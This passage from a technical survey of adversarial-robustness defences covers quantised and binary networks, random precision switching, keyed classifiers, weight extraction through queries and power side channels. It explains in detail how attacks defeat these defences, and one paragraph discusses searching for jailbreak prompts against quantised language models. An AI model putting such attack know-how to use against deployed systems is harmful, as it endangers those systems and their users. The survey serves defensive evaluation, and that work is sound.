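This is a problem for defences that rely on faults at inference, when the network is in use. They need faults large or frequent enough to change some of the network's answers, at a voltage where the device still works. On this graphics processor, the faults hardly affected the answers even at the lowest stable setting, so there may be no such voltage.

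Both 2021 defences were tested with simulated faults, which avoided the question. Majumdar and colleagues lowered the voltage of a real chip, but the processor that shared its power supply kept crashing, so they flipped bits artificially. In their main results, half the bits in each affected number were wrong, a far larger error than a few flipped mantissa bits. Islam and colleagues simulated a fault in one operation out of ten, while the highest rate they list for the Intel processor was one in 100,000. Their detector needs about 2,550 multiplications per verdict, so at the Intel rate it would give around 39 verdicts for every fault.

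Other hardware may behave differently, and earlier studies of reprogrammable chips did find that low voltage reduced accuracy. Lowering the voltage could also affect adversarial examples that lie just past a decision boundary without changing accuracy on ordinary pictures, since those examples are the easiest to push back across it. Running such examples on the graphics processor at both voltages would measure this effect, and running PGD examples that use the full budget would show whether any of it remains under a stronger attack.

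## Quantisation and randomly switched precision

Many chips store a network's numbers with fewer bits than the software that trained it. This rounding, called quantisation, saves memory and energy. Unlike the approximate multiplier, which is a special circuit, quantisation is standard practice, so many existing devices would already have any protection it provides. In early tests, quantisation did seem to protect networks. Better attacks then removed most of that protection, and some designers turned to switching the precision at random.

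### What rounding does to a gradient

Suppose a network rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 0.25. Both 0.60 and 0.62 become 0.50, so the difference of 0.02 between them disappears. But 0.63 becomes 0.75, so raising 0.62 by 0.01 raises the result by 0.25.

The rounded values form a staircase. An attacker who computes the slope at 0.60 gets zero, because that point is on a flat step. Comparing the results at 0.62 and 0.63 gives a slope of 25, although the staircase has an average slope of 1. Neither number helps much in finding the direction in which the network's error grows.

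Designers face the same difficulty when they train a quantised network. They usually solve it with a straight-through gradient, which ignores the rounding. An attacker can use the same method, which amounts to BPDA. Rounding alone is therefore a weak obstacle, but gradients can also vanish at a quantised network's output.

### Networks with one-bit weights

In the most extreme form of quantisation, each weight is either +1 or −1. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, tested such networks on handwritten digits. They used the one-step FGSM attack, both directly on each network and with examples made on a substitute network. The table gives the accuracy left when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the full brightness range.

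| Network | Direct attack | Attack through a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17% | 73% |
| Binary | 78% | 39% |
| Binary, with a learned scaling factor | 16% | 54% |

The substitute attack does more damage to the binary network than the direct attack does, despite having less information, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. Under direct attack, the binary network appears far more robust than the full-precision one, but the scaling factor, a small number that shrinks the values inside the network, removes this advantage completely.

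Galloway and colleagues traced the effect to the size of the logits, the raw class scores. The logits in one of their binary networks were about four times as large as those in the comparison networks. Very large logits make a network almost certain of its answer, so a small change to the picture barely alters the loss.

They also tried a random version, which redrew the weights of one layer as +1 or −1 on every run, so each step of an attack faced a different network. After 100 steps of a Carlini–Wagner attack, it had 71% accuracy, while nearly all the full-precision networks had none. But after 1,000 steps its accuracy was down to 38%, which suggests that the attack was averaging out the randomness. Against substitute attacks, random networks with adversarial training kept 56% to 78% accuracy, while similar networks with fixed weights kept about 95%.

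### Repairing the gradient

Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, found a simple way around the large logits. The attacker multiplies all of them by a positive number β before computing the loss. This never changes which class has the highest score, so the attacker is still attacking the same classifier. The gradient becomes

$$\nabla_x L = -\beta\,\big(y - p(\beta)\big)^{T} J$$

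where $y$ is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, $p(\beta)$ is the list of probabilities after scaling, and $J$ contains the slope of every logit with respect to every pixel.

If the correct class in a two-class network leads by 20, its probability is about two billionths below 1, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The bracket is then zero, and so is the gradient. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it works with tiny values, but a zero gradient gives it no direction. With β = 0.1, the lead becomes 2, the probability is 0.88, and the gradient is usable again.

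A very small β can weaken the attack. An adversarially trained full-precision network kept 48.73% accuracy under ordinary PGD, but 61.27% under PGD with β fixed at 0.1. Gupta and Ajanthan therefore fit β to the network. One method sets β so that signals keep roughly the same strength from the pixels to the logits. The other sets it to the value at which the gradient responds most to small changes in the image.

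The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. A restart repeats the attack from a new random starting point.

| Network | No attack | PGD | PGD, 20 restarts | Rescaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
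| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

Binary networks with ordinary training retained practically no robustness. With adversarial training, they retained about 39% to 42%, compared with 47% for the full-precision network. The protection came from adversarial training, and one-bit weights reduced it.

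Square Attack reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations to 21.45%, while rescaled PGD reduced it to 0.03%, so testing with Square Attack alone would have missed much of the network's vulnerability. Researchers often use attacks without gradients to check for gradient masking, but these attacks also have trouble when small changes to the image have no visible effect on the output.

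Masking also depends on the network's design. Binary networks for ImageNet usually keep their first and last layers at full precision and include scaling factors, and Gupta and Ajanthan found that plain PGD fooled them every time. This may help explain why *ARBiBench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven binary networks, found opposite patterns on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under white-box attacks. *ARBiBench* also reports that binary networks were consistently more robust under black-box attacks, but the Square Attack result above is a reason for caution about that finding.

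### How rounding can strengthen an attack

Rounding should remove small perturbations, as it did with the change from 0.60 to 0.62, and it can do this well at the input. Handwritten digit images are mostly pure black and pure white, so if the attacker can change each pixel by 0.3, rounding at a threshold of 0.5 restores nearly all of them. In *QuSecNets*, Khalid, Ali and colleagues (2018) added an input-rounding layer to a digit classifier and reported that its accuracy under FGSM rose from 1.48% to 97.51%. They found no comparable gain on CIFAR-10, where most colours lie between the extremes. The digit result may also be too high, because their layer imitates rounding with steep curves that are almost flat near black and white, which weakens the gradient that FGSM needs.

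Inside a network, the effect can reverse. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, rounded the activations of a large CIFAR-10 classifier and attacked it with FGSM at 8/255, using straight-through gradients:

| Bits per activation | No attack | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% |
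| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% |

With five bits, the network is as accurate as before on clean pictures but nine percentage points less accurate under attack. Testing only on clean pictures would therefore miss this loss.

Lin and colleagues explain the loss by following the perturbation through the layers. They compared the activations for clean and attacked pictures after the first layer, with and without three-bit rounding. Rounding brought the two closer for perturbation budgets up to about 3/255 and pushed them further apart for larger ones. Each later layer can enlarge the perturbation it receives. If every layer enlarged it by 20%, it would be about 165 times as large after 28 layers. By then it is big enough to push values over a rounding threshold, and each crossing adds an error of one full rounding step.

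Their remedy limits this growth during training by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{l}\big\lVert W_l^{T}W_l - I\big\rVert^2$$

Here $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$, $I$ is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A layer with $W_l^{T}W_l = I$ preserves the length of any disturbance, so a network near this condition shouldn't amplify an attack much.

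With λ = 0.001, accuracy under FGSM was 49.1% at full precision and between 49.8% and 51.8% with one to five bits. The penalty therefore accounts for most of the improvement, about ten points, and rounding adds at most three. PGD, a stronger attack, removes nearly all of this improvement. With ten steps at 8/255, a one-bit network trained with the penalty kept 4% accuracy, compared with 1% for an ordinary network. Adding the penalty and one-bit rounding to PGD adversarial training raised accuracy from 44% to 50%, a more useful gain.

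They report that the method also consistently helped against transfer attacks, but their CIFAR-10 figures include exceptions. Without adversarial training, the method lowered accuracy on transferred PGD examples at 8/255 from 64% to 50%.

The same paper includes a good test for masking. Another group had reported that rounding activations gave strong protection when they were first passed through tanh, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. Lin and colleagues reproduced this with two-bit activations and adversarial training. The network kept 71.03% accuracy under direct PGD, 20 points more than at full precision, but only 61.57% under examples transferred from another model. When they replaced tanh with a simpler function, accuracy under direct PGD was 48.90%, slightly lower than at full precision. The flat ends of the curve had hidden the gradient, and rounding had added no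 protection.

### Quantised networks on small devices

Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, studied networks for microcontrollers, the cheap low-power processors in sensors and household appliances. The standard software for these chips uses 8-bit or 16-bit whole numbers and varies the position of the binary point from layer to layer, so an attacker can't compute exact gradients. They therefore attacked the quantised networks directly with methods that need no gradients, and transferred other examples from the 32-bit original. These are their CIFAR-10 results:

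| Attack | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| Square Attack, run on each network | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% |
| Square Attack, transferred from 32-bit | 6.1% | 37.4% | 29.9% |
| DeepFool, transferred from 32-bit | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack, transferred from 32-bit | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |

AutoAttack reduced the eight-bit network to 9.8% accuracy with examples prepared entirely on the 32-bit version, so testing with only the direct Square Attack would greatly overestimate the protection that eight bits give. Many of DeepFool's examples failed on the quantised copies, as they had on approximate hardware, because they only barely fool the original.

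Costa and Pinto attribute the gap between direct and transferred Square Attack to gradient masking. They estimated gradients by making small changes to the input and found that 88% of gradient entries were zero at 8 bits, compared with 70% at 32 bits.

The paper also concludes that lower precision moves pictures further from the decision boundary. Part of the evidence is that a label-only attack needed an average change of 1.38 (in Euclidean distance) to fool the 8-bit network and 0.19 to fool the 32-bit one. The AutoAttack examples contradict this conclusion. The 8-bit network got more than 90% of them wrong, although their average distance from the original pictures was 0.17. The decision boundary was therefore still close to the pictures, and the label-only attack had failed to find a short path to it.

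### Random Precision Switch

Some examples do fail when the precision changes, as the DeepFool results show. A device that changes its precision unpredictably might therefore leave the attacker unsure which version to attack. In 2021, a group of hardware researchers proposed this as Random Precision Switch (RPS), along with a chip designed to run it. *Double-Win Quant* (2021) presents a closely related method of random-precision training and inference. The procedure is roughly as follows:

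1. Train one set of weights while rounding it to a randomly chosen number of bits at each training step, so that the network learns to work at every precision in the set.
2. When a picture arrives, draw one of these precisions at random.
3. Round the weights and activations to that precision and compute the label.
4. Draw again for the next picture.

The device has to store only one network, and the low-precision runs save energy. However, the chip needs multipliers that can work with different numbers of bits.

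The inventors of RPS reported that it improved both robustness and efficiency. Switching precision can mislead an attacker only if an attack prepared at one precision works poorly at another, and an attacker can prepare for several at once. According to Samavatian and colleagues, RPS chooses among at most 12 precisions, so the attacker could compute the gradient at every one of them at each step of the attack and average the results exactly, without the random sampling that EOT usually needs.

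### An attack on five precisions at once

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a device chooses among five precisions with equal probability. It classifies 40% of pictures correctly when the attack and the device use the same precision, and 70% when they differ. An attacker who always prepares for one precision leaves

$$\tfrac{1}{5}\times 40\% + \tfrac{4}{5}\times 70\% = 64\%$$

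This is 24 points better than a fixed precision. An attacker who optimises one perturbation against all five might do better, but the two accuracies alone can't tell us. Suppose the pictures fall into three groups:

| Pictures | Share | Precisions fooled by an attack on one | Fooled by the best joint attack, if weaknesses are compatible | Fooled by the best joint attack, if weaknesses conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
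| Robust at every precision | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| One perturbation works everywhere | 30% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Each precision needs its own perturbation | 30% | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| **Accuracy left** | | **64%** | **40%** | **64%** |

In the compatible case, the attacker can combine the changes for all five precisions within one budget, for instance because they affect different parts of the picture, so random switching gives no benefit. In the conflicting case, fooling one precision requires brightening certain pixels and fooling another requires darkening them. No perturbation can do both, so the 24-point gain is real.

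Both cases produce the same 40% and 70%, so establishing how robust the switching is requires a joint attack, not a table of attacks transferred between precisions, however large the differences in that table. Accuracy under a joint attack can't fall below 40% here, because every precision still gets the first group right.

Even in the conflicting case, an attacker who can retry has the same advantage as against other random defences, and would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

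### Joint attacks in practice

Sen, Ravindran and Raghunathan (2020) proposed *EMPIR*, a defence that combines full-precision and low-precision networks. They reported better accuracy under four white-box attacks, with less than 25% extra computation. The CIFAR-10 version takes the majority vote of one full-precision network and two networks that use only two to four bits.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the three-network ensemble by running 100 steps of PGD on the networks' averaged probabilities. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. They had expected to need a more refined attack, because an attack on the vote needs only two networks to be wrong and the average doesn't take that into account.

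EMPIR uses all three networks each time, but its result also limits how well switching between them at random could have worked. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least two of the three networks are wrong. A device that picked one at random would be right at most a third of the time on those pictures, and at most about 34% of the time overall. EMPIR's networks were trained separately, whereas RPS uses a single set of weights, so its different precisions have more in common. However, adversarial training could leave fewer perturbations for a joint attack to find, so the EMPIR result doesn't show whether such an attack would succeed against RPS.

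Samavatian and colleagues tested RPS itself with a less informed attack, preparing examples at a fixed precision of 4 or 16 bits and again aiming for high confidence in the wrong answer. Random switching restored the correct label for fewer than 20% of the most confident examples. The attacks had no fixed budget, so this result can't be compared with those at 8/255. It does show that changing the precision adds too little disturbance to undo most strong examples, even when the attacker has prepared for only one setting.

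Training may work against RPS too. Training at random precisions pushes a network to give the same answer at each one, and Gao and colleagues found that this invariance undoes random defences.

### When a random mixture helps

RPS is an example of a randomised ensemble, which keeps several classifiers and uses one at random for each input. Let $q_i$ be the probability of choosing classifier $f_i$. For a picture $x$ with correct label $y$, the mixture's accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation is

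$$1 - \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;\sum_i q_i\,\mathbf{1}\big[f_i(x+\delta)\neq y\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. The attacker has to choose one δ before the draw. If the attacker could choose a separate δ for each classifier, the result would be the average of the classifiers' individual robust accuracies. A single δ can't do more damage than that, so the mixture is always at least as robust as its members are on average.

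A random mixture of classifiers can be more robust than the best classifier in it. If an attacker can fool either of two classifiers on a picture, but never both with the same change, each has a robust accuracy of zero on that picture, while an equal mixture has 50%. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues treated defence as a game between a designer who picks a classifier and an attacker who picks perturbations, and showed that a random mixture can beat deterministic classifiers in the worst case. Their method for building such a mixture, BAT, trains a second classifier on adversarial examples made for the first.

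The theory is sound, but the benefit depends on the classifiers having conflicting weaknesses, and tests can easily exaggerate how much they conflict. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) found in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that existing adaptive attacks gave "an overly optimistic estimate of robustness". Their attack, ARC, which is designed for randomised ensembles, broke BAT.

An averaging attack can miss a change that fools every classifier. Suppose the attacker can change two features of an input by a total Euclidean distance of at most 1. Classifier A fails if the first feature rises by more than 0.5, and classifier B fails if the second does. Raising both by 0.7 fools both classifiers and stays within the limit. But if the loss of A rises five times as fast as the loss of B, the average loss is highest when the first feature rises by 0.98 and the second by 0.20. An attack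 that maximises the average loss will therefore make A extremely wrong and leave B right. The measured accuracy would be 50%, although the strongest attack within the limit reduces it to zero.

An attacker can avoid this by counting how many classifiers are wrong and concentrating on those still right. The problem is particularly likely with mixed precisions, because quantisation can change the size of the logits, as it did in the binary networks of Galloway and colleagues. The precision with the steepest loss could then dominate the average gradient. A convincing test of RPS would therefore rescale the logits at each precision and use an attack such as ARC, as well as averaging the gradients.

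Dbouk and Shanbhag still consider randomised ensembles promising because they need little computation, since the device evaluates only one classifier per input. They recommend looking for versions with a mathematical proof of robustness.

### Quantised language models

Language models are often quantised to eight or four bits so that they fit on smaller computers. The usual attack on them is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Quantisation slightly changes the weights that produce refusals, and such small changes can make a model more likely or less likely to refuse. In 2025 experiments by Büchel and colleagues, analog noise made one language model refuse fewer harmful requests and another refuse slightly more.

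Those were ordinary requests, which don't measure resistance to an attacker who searches for a prompt that works. If the quantised model's weights are public, such an attacker can run the search directly on that model, because its rounding is fixed. A jailbreak that stops working after quantisation may therefore have failed only because the attacker wrote it for the full-precision version. Running a separate search on each version, with the same number of attempts, would show whether the quantised model is harder to jailbreak.

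## Secret keys inside classifiers

A designer can answer the criticism that a defence relies on obscurity by publishing everything about it except a key, as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends. Researchers tried this on network intrusion detectors before image classifiers. In both fields, attackers recovered keys or found attacks that worked without them.

### Keyed intrusion detectors

KIDS, a keyed intrusion detector from 2010, learns what ordinary network traffic looks like and raises an alarm when traffic deviates from it. It splits traffic into words at characters determined by a secret key, so both the learned model and the anomaly score depend on the key. Without the key, an attacker supposedly can't tell whether a disguised attack will pass as normal.

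*Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (2015) shows that an attacker who can send probes and get feedback needs only a few queries to recover the key. Having many possible keys does little to prevent this. The key is the set of byte values that serve as breaks, so if any set of the 256 values is allowed, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. But an attacker who can test one value at a time can find the whole set in 256 tests.

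*Randomized anagram revisited* describes a similar attack on Anagram, a detector that learns short sequences from normal traffic and uses a secret mask to process each packet. The attacker recovered the mask after sending chosen inputs for a short time. Knowing the mask made Anagram easier to evade than if it had used no randomisation.

### Scrambling pictures with a key

In 2018 Taran and colleagues proposed shuffling all the pixels of a picture in a secret order before classifying it. This destroys the spatial patterns that image networks rely on. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, measured its accuracy without an attack at 65.16% on CIFAR-10 and 9.99% on ImageNet. They keep more of the spatial structure by scrambling only within small blocks:

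1. Cut the picture into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a block contains 48 numbers.
2. Use the key to scramble the 48 numbers, in the same way in every block.
3. Put the blocks back in their places and classify the result with a network trained on pictures scrambled with the same key.

The experiments tested three kinds of scrambling. Pixel shuffling reorders the 48 numbers, which can be done in 48! ways, or about 2²⁰³. Bit flipping picks half of the numbers, which can be done in about 2⁴⁵ ways, and replaces each value $v$ in that half with $255 - v$. FFX encryption also picks half of the numbers but replaces each value using a small cipher.

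In the main white-box test, the attacker knew the weights and the algorithm, and ran 50 steps of PGD at 8/255 with a key they chose. In a stronger test, the attacker first searched for a better key by starting from a random one, trying swaps between pairs of entries, and keeping a swap if it made the network more accurate on a batch of 128 pictures.

| Scrambling, 4 × 4 blocks | Possible keys | Accuracy without attack | PGD success, attacker's own key | PGD success after key search |
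|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling | 2²⁰³ | 91.84% | 3.30% | 3.70% |
| Bit flipping | 2⁴⁵ | 93.41% | 4.64% | 77.76% |
| FFX encryption | 2⁴⁵ | 92.30% | 1.96% | 3.27% |

An ordinary network was 95.45% accurate without an attack, but PGD fooled it every time. With FFX encryption, accuracy under PGD was 91.48%, far higher than that of any adversarially trained model.

The search broke bit flipping after trying at most 11,280 of about 32 trillion possible keys. A block has 1,128 pairs of entries, and the attacker went through them ten times. The search succeeded because a partly correct key makes the network partly accurate, so the attacker could tell whether each swap helped.

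Smaller blocks are weaker still. A 2 × 2 block has 12 numbers, and there are only 924 ways to choose half of them. FFX encryption with these blocks gave the best result under PGD, 93.01%, but an attacker could try all 924 keys. AprilPyone and Kiya ran their key searches only on 4 × 4 blocks.

They also assume that the attacker never sees the network's output for a correctly scrambled picture. Even in their query attacks, the attacker submitted pictures with the wrong key. But one of their proposed uses is a self-driving car that stores the key and applies it to every camera image. Anyone with access to such a car could run Square Attack through the correct key without knowing the key.

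### Bypassing the key

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, found a way to attack keyed classifiers without guessing the key or querying the deployed system. Their attacker has the classifier's weights and training data, and trains a replacement for the secret scrambling step:

$$\psi^{*} = \arg\min_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\; L\big(f_{\theta}(h_{\psi}(x)),\,y\big)$$

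Here $f_\theta$ is the stolen classifier, whose weights stay fixed, and $h_\psi$ is a small layer with adjustable weights $\psi$. The attacker trains $h_\psi$ until the classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly, then runs PGD through both parts and submits the resulting pictures to the real system.

For pixel shuffling, $h_\psi$ was a single linear layer. Shuffling 48 numbers is the same as multiplying them by a 48 × 48 matrix with a single 1 in each row and column. A layer that acts on one block at a time therefore has 2,304 numbers to learn. Gradient descent can adjust all of them together instead of testing 2²⁰³ orders. The attack reduced accuracy at 8/255 to 0%. Without this bypass, examples transferred from an adversarially trained model had already reduced it to about 21%.

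Rusu and colleagues also designed their own keyed defence, LINAC, which is harder to imitate. For every picture, it trains a small network to predict each pixel's colour from its position. A 64-bit key determines the network's starting weights and the order of the pixels in training. Training stops after 320 steps, while the network still reproduces the picture imperfectly. LINAC then passes 256 numbers per pixel from the network's middle layer to the classifier. This roughly doubles the computation needed to classify a picture.

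They tried 100,000 random keys. With a wrong key, the classifier was about 30% accurate on average and 57% at best, compared with 93.08% for the correct key. They then tried several attacks that don't need it:

| Source of the adversarial examples | Accuracy left on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.91% |
| Ten LINAC networks with keys chosen by the attacker | 75.64% |
| Ten modified LINAC networks, attacked with BPDA | 51.17% |
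| All 23 substitute models together | 37.04% |
| Bypass layer | 35.32% |

With the bypass layer in place of LINAC, the classifier was 95.35% accurate on clean pictures, better than with the correct key. PGD then reduced its accuracy to 0%, so the classifier itself had no robustness. The remaining 35% comes from differences between the bypass and the real encoding, which a closer imitation might remove. That 35% is already below the 53% average for the adversarially trained models in Bunzel's comparison. Rusu and colleagues don't claim that LINAC is robust, and their attackers couldn't query the deployed system either.

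### What makes a secret a key

A secret has to meet four conditions to protect a classifier in the way a key protects a cipher:

- It has too many possible values to guess.
- The defender can replace it cheaply.
- The system's outputs don't reveal it.
- A nearly correct value is useless to an attacker.

Designers usually concentrate on the number of possible values, which is the easiest condition to meet, but a large number helps only if the defender chooses among them unpredictably. The LINAC key was the first 64-bit number from a standard random number generator started with the seed 42, which is popular among programmers. A fixed seed is fine for a reproducible experiment, but if a product generated its key this way, an attacker who guessed the seed could reproduce the key.

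Replacing a key takes much more computation for a classifier than for a cipher, because the network learns to classify pictures scrambled with one particular key. AprilPyone and Kiya trained for 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training pictures, and LINAC's classifier took 1,000. Replacing LightOn's optical matrix would require less retraining, about ten minutes, but the matrix fails the last condition.

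That condition is the hardest to meet. With a good cipher, a 128-bit key with one wrong bit gives the same kind of nonsense as a key with 60 wrong bits, so the attacker can't tell which guess was closer and may have to try up to 2¹²⁸ keys. If the cipher instead gave slightly more readable text whenever the key was slightly better, the attacker could find the key in about 128 trials by flipping each bit in turn and keeping the improvements.

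Classifiers tend to give this kind of feedback. Gradient descent can train them only because small changes to their weights usually cause small changes in their answers, and users need them to tolerate slightly noisy pictures. Even LINAC, with its elaborate encoding, was right about three times as often as chance when given a random wrong key.

Making the key more sensitive wouldn't solve the whole problem, because an attacker can find a working perturbation on a rough copy of the classifier. The bypass layers contained no estimate of the key.

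### Keyed defences from 2025 and 2026

Some recent defences use keys for other purposes, with more modest claims. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) describes a defence against tampering with a network's stored weights. A key reorders and rescales the network's channels, which makes the most sensitive weights harder to locate. A layer with 64 channels has more than 10⁸⁹ possible orders, but the paper doesn't present the method as a standalone cryptographic defence. According to the paper, channel statistics may let an attacker sort the channels into rough groups. If those were eight groups of eight, about 10³⁷ orders would remain.

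*SpanKey* (2026) controls who can use a network by feeding key-dependent signals into its layers. It offers no cryptographic guarantee either, and discusses feasible ways for an attacker who has the weights but not the key to bypass the control. It also relies on limiting the number of queries, since unlimited queries could help an attacker estimate the secret.

In *Authority Backdoor* (2025), a model works properly only when the input contains a secret pattern. An adaptive attacker reconstructed a pattern that restored accuracy to over 90%. The designers then trained the model with heavy noise, after which the attacker's pattern brought accuracy to only about 15% on one network. They describe it as the same pattern that had worked before, so the result may show only that a pattern made for the original model fails on the hardened one. A fairer test would search for a new pattern on the hardened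 model, averaging over the noise.

The attacker in *Provable Adversarial Detection* lacks only a string of secret bits, so they can guess many strings and average over them, which is EOT over keys instead of runs. This works if perturbations made for one key also work for another, which they may not. AprilPyone and Kiya averaged over 30 keys and succeeded on only about 5% of pictures at best, but a bypass later broke pixel shuffling completely. A defence that survives averaging over guessed keys therefore still needs to be tested against an attacker who learns from the deployed model.

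### Recovering weights through queries

Attackers can also recover a network's hidden weights from its outputs. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov treated this as a code-breaking problem in 2020, as Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) recount in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*. Their attack applies to networks of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs zero until the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, then rises in a straight line. The network's output therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and each crease marks where one neuron switches on or off.

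Suppose the attacker finds an input $x$ on the crease of a first-layer neuron with weights $w$. For a small step $\delta$,

$$f(x+\delta) + f(x-\delta) - 2f(x) = g\,(w\cdot\delta)\ \text{in size}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad g\,|w\cdot\delta|$$

where $g$ is a constant set by the later layers. Anywhere else, the result is zero. If the weights are 2 and −3 and $g$ is 1, a step of 0.01 in the first input gives 0.02, and the same step in the second gives 0.03. A step in both gives 0.01. It would have given 0.05 if the weights had the same sign, so the attacker knows they are either (2, −3) or (−2, 3). A separate procedure finds the correct sign, and the attacker moves on to the next layer.

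A keyed shuffle would not stop this attack, because shuffling the inputs has the same effect as rearranging the first layer's weights. An attacker who queried the complete system would recover the rearranged weights and could ignore the key.

The original attack needed the network's raw scores. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), Chen, Dong and colleagues used only labels to extract a network with 100,000 parameters in several hours on a single processor core, but the work needed to find the signs grew exponentially. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reduced this growth to polynomial.

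This doesn't hold for every network. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, pointed out that some neurons are almost always on, so the inputs at which they switch off are hard to find, and exponentially harder in deeper networks. They proposed recovering these neurons' weights from the next layer.

The same researchers, Ito, Miura and Todo, then carried out the whole attack on trained networks using only labels. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports copies that gave the same label as the original on over 98% of inputs. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and the test inputs were random numbers, not pictures. In a larger network with five layers of 128 neurons, their new method correctly recovered 506 of 510 signs, but this tested only one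 step of the attack.

Other limits on extraction are disappearing. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) made label-only extraction several orders of magnitude faster, including for the convolutional network LeNet-5. Liu and colleagues removed the need to know a convolutional network's design in advance. Each neuron in such a network reads only a small patch of the picture, so the positions of the non-zero weights reveal the patch size and spacing. They recovered the design of every network they tested, with few extra queries.

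These attacks still assume very precise arithmetic. In the example above, random errors of 0.02 in each output would hide all three measurements unless the attacker averaged many runs. Rounding to eight bits would add false creases. Noisy or quantised hardware may therefore make exact extraction much harder, but an attacker who only wants adversarial examples can train an approximate substitute.

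### Leaks through the power supply

Sapui's simulated attacks on stored weights showed that hidden values also leak through a chip's power consumption. In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) used power measurements to identify the pictures a victim was classifying. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits users can rearrange. If two customers share one, the attacker's half can include a sensor that detects small voltage changes caused by the victim's half.

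The voltage depends partly on how many ones a number has in binary. For example, the brightness values 127 (01111111) and 128 (10000000) are almost the same, but 127 has six more ones. The attacker reconstructs a map of these counts and gives it to a classifier trained on such maps.

As a defence, Etim and colleagues replaced every pixel value using a fixed public table before the victim's network processed the picture. The replacement had a different number of ones and was at most 30, 60 or 90 brightness levels away. The defence was meant to hide the pictures, not the network's weights. They tested it in software on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. These are the results when the victim and the attacker both used ViT-L/16, a large image classifier:

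| Largest change in brightness | Victim's accuracy | Attacker's accuracy | Attacker's accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 levels | 67.6% | 54.0% | 58.4% |
| 60 levels | 25.2% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| 90 levels | 23.5% | 45.5% | 56.5% |

Without the defence, the victim's accuracy was 79.7%. At 90 levels, the defence appeared to hinder the attacker, but three rounds of retraining on altered pictures raised the attacker's accuracy from 45.5% to 56.5%. After retraining, the attacker's accuracy was only two points lower at the strongest setting than at the weakest, while the victim's was 44 points lower. The table had changed each pixel's count by just one but its brightness by nearly the full allowance.

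Etim and colleagues call the defence a "non-adaptive obfuscation technique rather than a durable defense", because anyone can reproduce the table and train on its output. Their attack has limits too. The hardware tests covered only a few pictures and a network's first layer, and they used a slowed clock and an amplified signal. The major cloud services the paper discusses also don't yet let customers share an FPGA.

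They suggest drawing a fresh secret pattern for each picture so that the attacker can't train on one fixed table. But an attacker could still train on many random patterns, and could average the readings when the victim processes the same picture repeatedly, as may happen with video. A test of the new defence would have to include both attacks.

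## Randomised smoothing: noise that works without secrecy

Attackers got past the keyed classifiers without learning the key. Randomised smoothing doesn't have this weakness, because its protection is mathematically proven. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the network, the method and the strength of the noise, and lacks only the individual random draws.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

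Take any classifier $f$ and run it on many copies of a picture, adding fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of each copy. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ gives the same label to every picture within a Euclidean distance of

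$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

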